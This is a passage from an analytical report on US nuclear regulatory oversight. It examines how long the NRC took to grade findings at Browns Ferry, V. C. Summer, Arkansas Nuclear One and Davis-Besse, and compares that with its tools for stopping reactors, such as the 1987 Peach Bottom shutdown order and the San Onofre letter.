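The plant's fire plan made the valve's failure far more serious. The NRC requires a reactor to be able to shut down safely after a fire in any part of the plant. For fires in the areas housing one loop of the cooling system, TVA's written instructions relied on the other loop, the one with the blocked valve, so a fire there could have left the operators with neither. In other kinds of accident, the working loop would still have been available. TVA's first estimate, which left out the fire plan, rated the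 failure White.

TVA said that the estimate for fires ignored other ways to get water to the core. The NRC normally gives credit for such actions only if the plant has written them into its procedures, trained its staff in them and kept the equipment available, and TVA had not written these into its fire instructions. NRC staff gave credit anyway to see what difference it would make. The estimated risk fell by a factor of about eight but the finding was still Red, so the original estimate must have been above roughly 8 in 10,000 per year. NRC staff also added fires in the control building, which they had previously left out. These contributed another 5 in 100,000, which would have been enough for a Yellow finding on its own.

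At the conference, TVA rated the finding Green, using the NRC's method for judging findings qualitatively. The NRC rejected this because its risk models had produced a reasonable estimate in time.

### The appeal

TVA appealed on 8 June, the last day of its 30-day limit. It mainly disputed the performance deficiency, the NRC's term for what TVA had done wrong. The NRC had by then changed its account of that. In February it had blamed poor design control and maintenance, but in May it accepted that these might not have been a main cause of the failure and blamed TVA's routine testing instead. The industry code required licensees to check that a valve's position indicators were accurate, and the NRC thought lights and stem movement were not enough to show this. A TVA spokesman told the Chattanooga Times Free Press that if TVA's programme was deficient, so were all the others. His argument had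 some merit, because the NRC's own guidance had changed from "must" to "should" on supplementing local observations with other measurements.

Victor McCree, the NRC's regional administrator, replied on 22 June that the appeal did not meet the agency's criteria, but he still set up an independent review. After that review, NRC's *Browns Ferry Red Finding and Notice of Violation* (2011) ended the matter on 16 August. McCree conceded that NRC staff and industry experts disagreed about the code and that it needed clarification. He then restated the deficiency more broadly, as a failure to establish adequate programmes for keeping motor-operated valves able to work. TVA had wrongly classed this valve as "passive" and left it out of a special testing programme. It had also failed to follow up the October 2008 test, which McCree now said gave evidence that the disc was detached. In May the NRC had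 called the same data ambiguous. The two positions are not quite contradictory, since an ambiguous reading may still deserve a closer look, but TVA could fairly complain that the NRC had relied on conflicting readings of the test to fault it.

TVA's 2012 report came close to accepting the August version, listing the wrong classification as one reason it had not found the failure earlier.

The colour stayed the same through these changes because the risk calculation depended on the valve's condition, regardless of which TVA practice was to blame. The months of argument over the deficiency affected what TVA had to correct but not the risk of running the reactor, since TVA had repaired the valve before the argument started.

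### Three years in column 4

The Red finding moved Unit 1 from column 3 to column 4 of the action matrix, backdated to the last quarter of 2010. In April 2010 the NRC had already finalised a Yellow finding on fire protection, along with a White one (Dalton, 2010, *NRC Makes Final Decision On Browns Ferry And St. Lucie Violations*).

The NRC split the large supplemental inspection into three parts. For the first, a team of five spent two weeks in September 2011 reviewing the testing of valves and pumps and TVA's handling of the failed valve. According to the NRC's *95003 Part 1 Inspection Public Exit Meeting* (2011), the team found the governing procedures generally acceptable but identified several problems, one of them about the accuracy of information TVA had submitted to the agency. The second part, on maintenance, ended in December 2011.

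The third part had to wait until TVA said it was ready, which it did in February 2013, 21 months after the Red letter. NRC's *95003 Supplemental Inspection* describes a 23-person team that reviewed the main programmes at all three units, TVA's long-term improvement plan and the plant's safety culture. The inspectors interviewed staff themselves and reviewed an outside assessment that TVA had commissioned. They concluded that TVA was running the plant safely and equipment was becoming more reliable, but that the improvement plan needed revision. Their new findings were preliminarily Green, apart from one that the NRC assessed under its enforcement policy.

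The NRC issued a confirmatory action letter only after this, in August 2013. NRC (2013) lists ten actions that TVA had promised to complete by 30 November, including improvements to its safety culture and its management of maintenance work. Nuclear Street's *TVA Resolves Red NRC Finding at Browns Ferry 1* (2014) reports that NRC officials told a public meeting in late January 2014 that TVA had dealt with the Red finding, though Unit 1 would stay in column 4 for the time being. The article adds that TVA had budgeted $130 million for safety improvements.

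All three units returned to normal oversight on 20 October 2014. The last open issue concerned control-room staffing in an emergency, so the four years overstate how long the NRC needed to deal with the valve. The plant then had three resident inspectors, according to Nuclear Street's *NRC Takes Browns Ferry Off Watch List* (2014). It had two in 2011.

### More inspection, no halt

The Red finding brought TVA a notice of violation and years of extra inspection, but Unit 1 kept running for most of that time. William Jones, an NRC regional official, described the finding as just short of ordering a shutdown, according to ENR's *NRC Will Rule by Month's End on TVA Nuclear Plant's Safety Status*, but a shutdown order would have been a much larger step.

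On 4 June 2011 Thomas Saporito, a member of the public, petitioned the NRC to suspend or revoke the Browns Ferry licence because of the valve. The staff declined to review the petition because they had already resolved the issue and he had offered no significant new information (NRC, 2011), so they did not need to say whether the reactor should be running.

McCree had given the NRC's answer the day after the Red letter, when he said that TVA had repaired the valve before returning the unit to service and that the plant "continued to operate safely." This is a strong argument against a shutdown order, which in May 2011 would have stopped a reactor over a valve that had been working for months. If the valve had still been broken, the technical specifications would have required a shutdown within days. The NRC's claim that the public was never in danger because no accident had occurred is less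 convincing, since the chance of an accident had risen substantially while the valve was blocked.

The repair did not fix the fire plan, which had turned a White problem into a Red one. At the April conference, most of TVA's changes to the plan were still only proposed, and TVA may not have opened the five similar valves until late that month. Those valves proved sound, and neither fact shows that Unit 1 should have been shut down. But the NRC could not know from the repair alone that the plant was safe to run, and it did not start its large inspection of the wider problems until the reactor had been back in service for months.

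## V. C. Summer and Arkansas Nuclear One: findings that took more than a year

The NRC took 198 days to decide on a final colour at Browns Ferry, but more than 400 days in each of two other cases. In both, most of that time passed before the NRC told the licensee what colour it was proposing. One case began in November 2022 with a cracked fuel pipe at V. C. Summer, a single-reactor plant in South Carolina. The other began in March 2013 with a fatal accident at Arkansas Nuclear One, a two-reactor plant.

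### The fuel pipe at V. C. Summer

Reactors have diesel generators to power their safety equipment if grid power fails. V. C. Summer has two, A and B. On 2 November 2022 its operators were running a 24-hour test on generator A when they noticed a small leak from a pipe that carries fuel to the engine. The leak grew for several hours until they stopped the engine. A crack had spread 140 degrees around the pipe, in the threads of a joint. Engineers concluded that the generator probably could not have run for the 24 hours that an emergency might require.

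Dominion Energy, the licensee, fixed the leak by replacing the cracked piece, then repeated the test and fitted a new piece to generator B as well. For the NRC to issue a finding, though, its inspectors had to show that Dominion should have prevented the crack, so they reviewed 19 years of maintenance records.

NRC's *Virgil C. Summer Nuclear Station* (2023), the preliminary letter on the case, lists the earlier failures. In October 2003 the fuel line on the same side of generator A ruptured at a threaded joint during a test, which the licensee blamed on someone's handling of the pipe. In August 2014 a joint on the other side of the engine leaked. The licensee concluded that a knock during maintenance in 2003 had damaged the joint and that a crack had grown over the next 11 years. Generator B had a similar crack that November. In March 2020 mechanics found a cracked part on generator A, and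 a few days later they found a crack in a piece they had just fitted.

Each time, the plant replaced the broken part and watched for more leaks. In 2020 it opened no report on the first crack and filed the later leaks in a category that required no evaluation. A standby generator rarely runs for more than 100 hours a year, so the engines had run for only a small part of their expected life between cracks, even though the failures came years apart and looked like separate accidents. The NRC concluded that Dominion had enough evidence to see that the piping's design left it vulnerable to ordinary maintenance work.

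The NRC had also recently warned Dominion about its handling of generator faults. On 18 October 2022, 15 days before the leak, it issued a White finding at the plant because Dominion had not properly assessed erratic behaviour in a generator's governor, which controls the engine's speed (NRC's *2022 Reactor Actions*).

### 336 days to a preliminary colour

| Date | Step | Days since the leak |
|---|---|---|
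| 2 November 2022 | generator A fails its test | 0 |
| 10 January 2023 | date before which the NRC saw no clear performance deficiency | 69 |
| 12 June 2023 | start of the inspection that the NRC cites for the violation | 222 |
| 14 August 2023 | inspection report describes an apparent violation | 285 |
| 13 September 2023 | panel of managers considers the colour | 315 |
| 4 October 2023 | preliminary letter, Yellow | 336 |
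| 31 October 2023 | Dominion sends a new risk analysis | 363 |
| 13 November 2023 | regulatory conference | 376 |
| 21 December 2023 | final letter, White | 414 |

The NRC classed the finding as self-revealing, so the 255 days it allows should have started with the leak and ended on 15 July 2023. The NRC has not published the start date it used. If it started counting on 10 January instead, the final letter was due by 22 September but came on day 345. Either way, the 255 days had run out before Dominion received a preliminary colour rating.

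In its yearly self-assessment, the NRC says the issue had no clear performance deficiency before 10 January, that "unforeseen circumstances" then kept several acting senior resident inspectors from doing the necessary review, and that the team could identify a suitable deficiency only after a significant technical review.

The first 69 days are easy to explain, because inspectors could not know at once whether the pipe had simply worn out. The problem with the acting inspectors is more serious. The senior resident leads the NRC's work at a plant, and an acting one fills the post temporarily. The agency has not said what the circumstances were or how many months of delay they caused, but it had earlier described conditions in which such a problem could arise. In 2022 its southeastern region, which covers V. C. Summer, filled only 87.5% of its resident posts with permanent staff, the lowest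 share of the four regions. The NRC said that vacancies there took months to fill, that some stand-ins stayed less than six weeks, and that when a resident inspector acted as senior, sometimes nobody covered the junior post.

The region expected no significant staffing challenges in 2023, and its figure rose to 93.8%, but the V. C. Summer case still stalled. A high regional average does little to keep a single issue from stalling, because that issue may depend on one person who knows its history and has time to pursue it.

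The technical review was probably the hardest part of the case, because the inspectors had to argue that a series of repairs, each with its own plausible explanation, revealed a weakness in the design. But most of the evidence was already in Dominion's files on the day of the leak, and the NRC has not suggested that Dominion withheld anything. Most of this delay seems to be due to the agency, and a smaller part to the difficulty of the question.

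The agency recommended no further action because it judged that the region's two late findings that year, at V. C. Summer and Browns Ferry, had no common cause. That is a weak reason for changing nothing, since a problem that occurs once can still have a remedy. For example, a rule could require a regional manager to take charge of any open issue whenever the senior resident inspector is replaced.

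### Six hours that changed the colour

The preliminary Yellow was based on an exposure time of 162 days, which the NRC's risk analyst divided into six intervals between runs of the generator. The most important accidents in the calculation started with a fire that cut the normal supply from the grid. If generator B then failed or was out of service too, and the operators could not restore power from another source, the plant would be in a station blackout, with no alternating current for its pumps. A steam-driven pump could still cool the reactor, but once the batteries ran down, it would do so only as long as the operators could control it.

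Dominion Energy asked for a regulatory conference six days after the letter, according to its *Regulatory Conference Supporting Documentation* (2023). It accepted the violation and disputed only the risk. It argued mainly that generator A would have run for about six hours before the pipe failed, and could have powered an electric pump that removes heat from the reactor during that time. Nuclear fuel gives off less heat the longer the reactor has been shut down, so if a blackout began six hours later, the operators would have more time to connect the portable equipment that plants keep for such emergencies. The NRC had not counted that equipment in its risk calculation for accidents where the steam-driven pump also failed early, because there would have been no time to use it.

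The NRC agreed. NRC's *Virgil C. Summer Nuclear Station* (2023), the final letter, explains that nobody had finished the necessary analysis of heat and water flow when the agency made its first estimate. With the six hours included, the result was White. The staff added that the new estimate applied only to the plant conditions and type of failure in this case. Some caution about the new estimate is reasonable, because the NRC had cited the 2003 rupture as evidence that a crack in this piping can spread quickly.

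The White finding put Dominion's plant in column 2 of the action matrix, backdated to 1 October 2023. A Yellow would have put it in column 3, with a larger supplemental inspection. The analysis that changed the colour arrived 27 days after the preliminary letter, and the whole exchange took 78 days. If the NRC had sent the same letter by 28 April 2023 and the exchange had run at the same pace, the final colour would have been equally accurate and inside the 255 days. The case is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears for the industry's argument that accuracy matters more than speed. The 27 days may understate the work, since Dominion had known of the apparent violation since August at the latest and had probably started before October.

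A report in Newsday said a leader at a watchdog group thought the NRC had been too lenient, because the problem had lasted long enough to justify the more serious colour. Dominion said the generators are needed only if two off-site power supplies are unavailable, and that this was the first time in 40 years that such a leak had disabled a generator. The 2003 rupture happened during a maintenance test, which may be why the company did not count it.

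In October 2023, Dominion Energy (2023) told a state body that it had replaced the affected piping on both generators and was redesigning the fuel system. It blamed vibration, a rigid pipe design and past maintenance that had left the pipes slightly out of line. On 21 December, the day of the final letter, it reported that the manufacturer had not properly documented an exception to the engineering code for the fuel piping (NRC's *Event Notification Report for December 21, 2023* (2023)). The plant had fixed the cracked pipe long before the NRC settled the finding's colour, but 13 months after the leak it was still working on the underlying weakness.

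### The accident at Arkansas Nuclear One

On 31 March 2013, during a refuelling shutdown of Unit 1 at Arkansas Nuclear One, contractors for the licensee, Entergy, were moving the stator, the stationary part of the main generator, which weighed more than 500 tons. The temporary frame holding it collapsed, killing one worker and injuring eight others.

The falling stator cut off Unit 1's grid power, and for several days the unit depended on its diesel generators to keep the fuel cool. Unit 2, which had been at full power, shut down automatically. The crash also broke a fire main, and water reached some of Unit 2's electrical equipment. No inspector had to decide whether to halt either reactor, because Unit 1 was already shut down and Unit 2's protection system acted at once.

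The NRC sent a team that spring. On 24 March 2014, 358 days after the accident, it issued a preliminary Red finding for Unit 1 and a preliminary Yellow for Unit 2. It found that Entergy had not properly reviewed the design of the lifting frame or made sure that the frame passed a load test. Entergy presented its case at a regulatory conference in May. The NRC issued final Yellow findings for both units on 23 June, 449 days after the accident and 91 days after the preliminary letter. Both reactors had returned to service in 2013.

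The case was 194 days late by today's measure but only one day late by the 90-day measure then in force. The NRC's Inspector General described this weakness in the older measure two years later. The reason the preliminary work took so long is less clear. The immediate cause of the accident was plain, but the risk was unusual because one event had affected two reactors in different operating states, one of them full of fuel and without outside power during refuelling. That probably explains part of the year, and the staff had no goal at the time that required them to work faster.

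The Yellow findings moved both units to column 3. Water from the broken fire main had also leaked into parts of the plant that flood barriers should have kept dry, and when inspectors followed this up they found unsealed openings in the barriers. In January 2015 the NRC issued another Yellow finding for each unit, and in March it moved the plant to column 4.

The large team inspection took place in early 2016, nearly three years after the accident. As at Browns Ferry, the licensee first had to assess its own performance and plan its recovery. The NRC issued a confirmatory action letter in June 2016, then closed it and returned both units to normal oversight in June 2018. It let the reactors run during their three years in column 4. The inspection did not result from the first Yellow finding alone, but without the stator accident the flooding problem might have gone unnoticed for longer. That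 is a reason for inspectors to keep looking after the broken equipment is repaired.

### Three late findings at Davis-Besse

Smaller overruns are easier to analyze. The Davis-Besse plant received three late final letters between 31 January and 19 April 2022, two of which concerned its diesel generators.

In one case, the licensee, Energy Harbor, had installed speed switches at Davis-Besse without setting the right voltage specification for them. The NRC issued a preliminary White finding on 9 December 2021, according to its final letter, *Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station*, and made the finding final on 1 March 2022. The NRC's published accounts give different dates for the failure behind the finding. Its list of enforcement actions cites a test on 27 May 2021 in which a generator did not reach the required voltage and frequency, 278 days before the finding became final. Its press release,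 NRC (2022), cites a failure to start on 4 September 2020, 543 days before the finding became final.

If the count began on 27 May 2021, the time divides like this:

| Stage | Days taken | Days the goals allow |
|---|---|---|
| failure to end of special inspection, 7 October | 133 | 120 |
| end of inspection to preliminary letter, 9 December | 63 | 45 |
| preliminary letter to final letter, 1 March | 82 | 90 |
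| Total | 278 | 255 |

The table uses the last day of the special inspection as the date of the exit meeting, which may be slightly off. The inspection began on 26 July, 60 days after the failure, so half of the first stage had passed by then. The case took 23 days longer than planned because two stages ran somewhat over and the last made up only eight days.

The second generator finding was about switch contacts. The NRC's preliminary letter, *Davis-Besse*, described a failure to develop a preventive maintenance schedule for inspecting parts, and rated the finding only as "greater than Green". The NRC held a regulatory conference on 1 February 2022 and finished 77 days later. The finding seems to have ended no higher than Green. In November 2022 the agency closed the White finding on the speed switches and wrote that Davis-Besse would stay in column 2 only because of its security finding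 (NRC (2022)).

Davis-Besse kept operating while the NRC graded the five violations from its special inspection. On 22 November 2021, two were still ungraded and NRC records showed the reactor at full power. A spokeswoman told The Blade (2021) that the agency was confident the reactor would run safely while the staff decided. The NRC said that the company had responded adequately to all five violations.

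The security finding was the cyber security case whose novelty may have slowed the NRC. Energy Harbor had not carried out certain parts of its approved cyber security plan, and the NRC graded this with its procedure for physical protection. That understandably took time, since criteria for guarding a site are hard to apply to a computer network. The NRC reissued its grading rules for security in November 2022, but attributed this and other revisions to staff feedback and its five-year review cycle.

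Three late findings in one region would normally have required a separate evaluation. The agency called that evaluation unnecessary because its general review of delays already included all three, so its response to Davis-Besse was the five recommendations of December 2022.

### Who caused the delay

| Case | What held it up | Where the cause mainly lay | What the NRC changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| V. C. Summer, 2023 | acting inspectors could not do the review, then a long study of old repairs | NRC, and partly the question | nothing specific |
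| Arkansas Nuclear One, 2014 | almost a year of work before a preliminary colour | probably the question, with no deadline to press the NRC | later began to count the early months in all cases |
| Point Beach, 2021 | staff disagreed over the grading rules | NRC | rewrote the rules and the panel's procedure |
| FitzPatrick, 2021 | long exchanges about the deficiency and the risk | NRC and licensee together | nothing specific |
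| Browns Ferry, 2023 | evidence about the cause came late | licensee | nothing specific |
| Davis-Besse, 2022 (cyber security) | first case of its kind | the question | general recommendations only |
| Davis-Besse, 2022 (generators) | inspection and drafting overran | NRC, as far as the dates show | general recommendations only |

The NRC made its most specific changes after Point Beach, where its own documents were at fault. Besides changing how panels escalate disagreements, it reminded staff in August 2021 that a panel can agree by email, and it required better records of uncertainty and of judgements that do not come from a calculation. In September it added guidance on incorrect packaging to the transport rules. An agency can fix a written rule quickly once it knows which sentence caused the dispute, and none of the late cases that the NRC explained in 2022 or 2023 was late because of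 that rule.

The delay at FitzPatrick is harder to attribute to one side. The staff wanted to be sure they had properly considered everything the licensee gave them, and the licensee was entitled to keep giving them more. The NRC sent the final White finding 53 days after the licensee's public objections, so most of the delay must have come earlier, while the two sides were discussing what the deficiency was. The licensee still contested the violation afterwards.

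At Browns Ferry in 2023, the NRC blamed the licensee for the late evidence. That excuse is a little weaker because, under the NRC's own guidance, inspectors do not need a full root-cause analysis to identify a deficiency. If the information they had was too poor even for that, the measure is unfair to the agency, because the late result counts against the NRC while the licensee faces no consequence for handing over evidence slowly. The pause that the staff recommended in 2022 would not obviously help, since it covers regulatory work outside the oversight process, not a licensee's delays within it.

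The third late finding of 2023, at Columbia, must have taken more than a year, since its case number dates from 2021. The NRC published no explanation for the delay. Its rules called for an individual evaluation only when a region had at least two late findings, and Columbia's was the only one in its region.

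## Peach Bottom, 1987, and the ways to stop a reactor quickly

The NRC can order a reactor to shut down immediately, without first settling a finding's colour. In 1987 it ordered a shutdown of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, seven days after learning that operators were sleeping in the control room. Findings had no colours then, because the Reactor Oversight Process did not begin until 2000, but the NRC has the same power today. It also has gentler ways to keep a reactor off, and licence conditions can require operators to shut a reactor down without any decision by the NRC.

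### A week in March 1987

The NRC already thought poorly of how Philadelphia Electric Company ran its two large reactors at Peach Bottom, Units 2 and 3. On a night shift in June 1985, an inspector saw the Unit 3 operator sitting at the controls with his eyes closed and his head tilted back. The operator denied being asleep and said he had been trying to make the inspector think he was. A year later the NRC fined the company $200,000 for a series of operator errors. According to the NRC's chronology of enforcement at the plant, the agency added a $50,000 fine in February 1987 because the company had dismissed an employee after legally protected activity. The NRC also kept three resident inspectors at Peach Bottom, while most two-reactor plants had two.

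Even so, the agency did not know how common the sleeping was until someone told it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987) records that the agency's regional office received information on 24 March 1987 that operators had been seen asleep on duty. Operators had been sleeping on shift for at least five months, particularly between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. The Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million* reports that an NRC official testified that a superintendent and most of the operators on the shift had once been asleep at the same time.

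The region responded the same day. Robert Gallo, a branch chief, wrote instructions for inspectors to watch the control room "essentially full time", and the watch began on 25 March. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Investigation of Alleged NRC Inspector Misconduct*, the region borrowed inspectors from elsewhere, including two from the Shoreham plant in New York State, and put two on each evening and night shift so that one could relieve the other.

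The inspectors could watch the reactor, but they were unlikely to catch any operators sleeping, because the operators had heard that they were there to check for it. In the early hours of 30 March, several operators noticed one of the inspectors struggling to stay awake, and door records show that both inspectors were out of the room for 27 minutes that night. The NRC later investigated a claim that an operator had twice had to wake the inspector, but did not substantiate it.

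Richard Matakas, of the NRC's Office of Investigations, interviewed people through the weekend of 28 and 29 March. According to *OI and Region I Cooperation on Peach Bottom* (Stello, 1987), his interviews established an immediate safety concern and enabled the agency to issue the order. Victor Stello, the Executive Director for Operations and the most senior member of the NRC's staff, issued it himself on Tuesday 31 March.

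Philadelphia Electric had 36 hours to shut Unit 3. Unit 2 was already down for refuelling. The NRC had concluded that shift supervisors either condoned the sleeping or should have known about it and stopped it, and that more senior plant managers also knew or should have known. Thomas Murley, who ran the regional office at the time, later told Maryland's members of Congress that the company could not or would not make its operators follow the rules, so the agency no longer had reasonable assurance that the plant would run safely. It therefore judged continued operation "an immediate threat to the public health and safety". The NRC filed his testimony with a regional lawyer's memo, Gutierrez's *Allegation of NRC Inspector Sleeping in Peach Bottom Control Room* (1987).

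This was a judgement about people. That September, the company's chairman told the commissioners that the plant had no serious hardware faults to prevent a restart. A risk model built around pumps and valves would have had few faults to assess.

The full investigation took much longer. Stello (1988) told the commissioners in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* that the Office of Investigations sent its report to the staff on 9 December 1987. That was 260 days after the tip, about as long as the NRC now allows to assign a finding its colour. If the agency had waited for the report, Unit 3 could have run for another 253 days. The agency needed to know who had slept, and when, to punish individuals, but it could decide to stop the plant without that information.

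In August 1988, the NRC proposed a fine of $1.25 million, its largest until then, and fines of $500 to $1,000 for each of 33 current or former operators. It had never fined individual operators before, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed*.

Seven days is therefore a fair measure of how fast the NRC acted on the tip. It excludes the five months or more of sleeping that three resident inspectors missed, and the 21 months since an inspector first saw an operator with his eyes shut.

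### Two years to restart

| Date | Step | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 24 March 1987 | regional office receives the tip | 0 |
| 25 March 1987 | near-continuous watch begins in the control room | 1 |
| 28 and 29 March 1987 | weekend interviews | 4 and 5 |
| 31 March 1987 | shutdown order | 7 |
| 2 April 1987 | latest date for Unit 3 to be shut | 9 |
| 7 August 1987 | company submits its first recovery plan | 136 |
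| 8 October 1987 | NRC sends its objections and defers its review | 198 |
| 9 December 1987 | investigators send their full report | 260 |
| 19 October 1988 | NRC accepts a revised plan | 575 |
| 17 April 1989 | commissioners vote to allow a restart | 755 |
| 26 April 1989 | NRC allows Unit 2 to run at up to 35% power | 764 |

The order had no end date. Before Philadelphia Electric could propose a restart, it had to give the NRC a comprehensive plan for running the plant safely and within the rules. In its first plan, the company blamed poor leadership at the plant, too few newly trained operators, a culture formed before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and a head office that was slow to react. The NRC objected that the company had not dealt with its failure to find its own problems and had not tied its remedies to the causes. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia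 Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) describes the exchanges that followed.

The company replaced all the plant's operations managers, put a manager with an engineering degree on every shift, and reorganised its head office. An NRC team inspected the changes in February 1989. In April the commissioners voted 3 to 0 to let the plant restart, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. Nine days later the regional administrator relaxed the order in stages, starting with Unit 2 at low power, because he wanted the company to show that its changes worked in a running plant. His letter, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modification of Requirements of Order* (1989), came 757 days after the order.

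The NRC had stopped the plant after a week's work, and it stayed shut for more than two years. Much of that time was spent on problems that the NRC could reasonably want fixed before a restart, and the company's weak first plan added months. But any official deciding whether to sign a similar order would have known from this case that a reactor might stay shut for years. J. L. Everett, the company's chairman, called the shutdown the most devastating event of his career there, according to the transcript in the NRC's *Briefing on the Status of Peach Bottom* (1987).

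### The order and the hearing afterwards

The NRC issues such orders under 10 CFR 2.202 (eCFR, *§ 2.202 Orders*, as of July 2026), a rule that dates from 1991 and has since been amended. The rule lets the NRC modify, suspend or revoke a licence by serving an order on the licensee. The order must state the violations the NRC alleges, or the "potentially hazardous conditions" or other facts that justify the action, so the agency does not need to prove a breach of a rule first.

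Normally the licensee can argue its case before an order takes effect. To make an order effective immediately, the NRC must find that public health, safety or interest requires it, or that the violation was wilful, and must give its reasons. It does not need a colour rating, risk calculation or panel vote. The regulation gives the power to "the Commission" and does not name an official who must sign. At Peach Bottom the Executive Director for Operations signed the order, while the decision on restart went to the commissioners for a vote.

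The rest of the procedure happens while the reactor is off:

1. The licensee must answer the order in writing, under oath, within 20 days unless the order sets another deadline. It can demand a hearing in the same period.
2. It can also ask the presiding officer, who runs the hearing, to set aside the immediate effect. It has to bring evidence that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error".
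3. The NRC's staff have five days to respond. They must then persuade the presiding officer that there is "adequate evidence" both for the order and for its immediate effect.
4. If the staff succeed, the order stays in force and the agency's decision on immediate effect is final.
5. If they fail, the presiding officer's ruling goes to the commissioners and has no effect until they decide.

The presiding officer cannot suspend the order in the meantime, so a licensee could win before the presiding officer and still not be allowed to run its reactor. The hearing on the order itself is supposed to be quick, but the staff can ask for a delay if there is good cause.

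The argument over an immediately effective order can last years. On 4 January 2006 the NRC issued one barring David Geisen, a former Davis-Besse employee, from nuclear work for five years. A licensing board ruled in 2009, and the commissioners affirmed its decision in 2010, when most of the five years had passed. The NRC's *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (2015), which clarified who has to prove what in such disputes, cites these rulings.

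Adequate evidence is a low standard of proof. At Peach Bottom, the NRC acted on one weekend of interviews and left the details for later. The law therefore does not explain why such shutdown orders are rare.

### Licence conditions that need no decision

The technical specifications leave the decision to the operators. At Browns Ferry, the plant with the blocked valve, the clause on the cooling system gave them a total of eight and a half days to restore a failed loop or bring the reactor to cold shutdown.

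The week and the 36 hours at Peach Bottom happen to add up to the same length of time. But the Browns Ferry clause deliberately allowed time for repairs, because the other loop could still cool the reactor. The operators could stop the reactor sooner, and nobody had to send inspectors, interview anyone or write an order.

The arrangement depends on operators noticing a fault and acting on it. At Browns Ferry nobody knew that the valve was blocked, so the time limit never started to run. At Peach Bottom the problem was the operators themselves. When the regulator no longer trusts the operators, it needs to issue an order, because it cannot rely on them to follow a licence condition.

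### San Onofre and the power of a letter

The NRC can often keep a reactor shut by agreement with its operator. On 31 January 2012 operators at San Onofre in southern California found a leak in a steam generator tube at Unit 3 and shut the reactor down rapidly. A steam generator has thousands of thin tubes that carry radioactive water from the reactor and heat the separate water that drives the turbine, so a leak lets radioactive water into the turbine's water. The operators followed the plant's own procedures, and the NRC's resident inspectors went to the control room to watch. Unit 2 was already shut for refuelling.

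Three tubes at San Onofre Unit 3 failed a pressure test on 14 March 2012, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) announced a special inspection team the next day (*NRC to Send Augmented Inspection Team to San Onofre Nuclear Generating Station*, 2012). The licensee, Southern California Edison, sent the NRC its plan of action on 23 March (Dietrich, *Steam Generator Return-to-Service Action Plan*, 2012). The NRC issued its *Confirmatory Action Letter* (2012) on 27 March, 56 days after the leak.

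Edison agreed to find out why the tubes were wearing so fast, correct the cause, and explain in writing how it would inspect and run the units. Neither unit would return to power until the NRC had reviewed Edison's answers. The regional administrator, Elmo Collins, said "the plant will not be permitted to restart" until the agency was satisfied, in a statement reposted in *SCE Commits to Repairs of SONGS Steam Generators* (Kearney, 2012).

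The 56 days hardly mattered for safety, because both reactors were off before the NRC wrote anything. The letter kept them off. Legally it recorded Edison's promises, and if Edison had broken them, the NRC would have had to consider an order. In practice all sides treated the letter as binding. In a later inspection letter, the NRC told Edison that it was "required" to submit its answers. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which often criticises the NRC, praised it in the *San Onofre Unit 2 Steam Generator Root Cause Report* (2012) for requiring the owner to keep both reactors shut.

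Both units were still shut in September 2012, when the NRC replied to a worried resident. They never ran again, and Edison announced in June 2013 that it would retire them. The NRC had used a letter with no penalty attached to keep two reactors off for longer than most orders would need to, though the cost and uncertainty of repairs must have been a major factor in Edison's decision.

The letter worked because Edison had little reason to resist. One of its units had damaged tubes, the other showed signs of wear, and it had no immediate prospect of running either safely. Philadelphia Electric had more reason to resist in 1987 because its reactor could still make electricity. The NRC would also have had little reason to trust managers who had tolerated the sleeping if they promised to keep operators awake.

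### Permission to keep running

The NRC can also use its discretion to let a reactor keep running. Suppose a pump will be back in service ten hours after its repair limit expires. The technical specifications would require the operators to shut the reactor down and restart it because of those ten hours, and a shutdown is itself a disturbance that can go wrong. The licensee can ask for a notice of enforcement discretion, in which the NRC chooses not to enforce the requirement. The NRC's *More About Notices of Enforcement Discretion* gives avoiding an unnecessary disturbance to the plant or a needless delay in starting up as typical reasons.

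The NRC grants the discretion temporarily. In guidance issued in December 2000, it acknowledged that the plant would be violating its licence during that period, and told staff to consider enforcement over whatever had caused the need for discretion. A request is useful only if the staff answer before the plant's time limit runs out, so they have to decide within hours or, at most, a few days. If the public needs immediate protection, operators may depart from the specifications without asking anyone.

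A licensee making such a request must assess the safety significance, propose measures to compensate, and justify the length of time it wants. The NRC expects about four requests a year, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Renews Paperwork for Nuclear Plant Mercy Rules*. The NRC's current guidance covers all operating power reactors except those under special oversight, so a plant that the agency has lost confidence in cannot use it.

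### No shutdown orders since 2000

The NRC does not appear to have ordered any operating power reactor to shut down since 2000. No plant appears to have entered column 5 of the action matrix either.

In March 1979 the NRC ordered five reactors to shut because of errors in the calculations of how their pipes would withstand an earthquake. Yet *Background to the 1987 Shutdown at Peach Bottom*, an undated page by the watchdog group Three Mile Island Alert, calls the 1987 order the first and only time the NRC ordered a nuclear plant shut, and Time's *Wake Me If It's a Meltdown* also described it as a first. Those descriptions are true at most of orders over operators' conduct.

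The empty fifth column is also less informative than it looks, because a plant that has already stopped can go straight to special oversight. Fort Calhoun in Nebraska stopped for refuelling in April 2011. After a flood, a fire and a series of inspection findings, the NRC put it under special oversight, which was in effect the treatment of column 5 without the shutdown order. The plant did not restart until December 2013.

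The record may simply mean that prevention works. When equipment fails and the operators know it, their licence requires them to shut the reactor down, usually long before the NRC could write an order. When the cause is unclear, a licensee like Edison has its own reasons to keep the reactor shut, and the terms are settled by letter. Inspectors and the matrix are meant to catch a decline even earlier, and in the latest assessment no reactor was in column 4 or 5.

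The threat of an order may also persuade licensees to comply without one, since they know what happened to Philadelphia Electric. Zack Pate, president of the industry's safety body, called Peach Bottom "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". A company that had watched a competitor lose two years of output would have good reason to agree to whatever the NRC put in a letter.

The same history supports a less reassuring explanation, that shutdown orders have become too disruptive for the NRC to use. The NRC has no quick way to undo one, because the licensee must first persuade it that the original problem is gone. An official who orders a shutdown on a week's evidence may stop a large power station for years, and will have to defend the decision at a hearing. The NRC can avoid this by sending more inspectors, proposing a fine or accepting a promise from the licensee.

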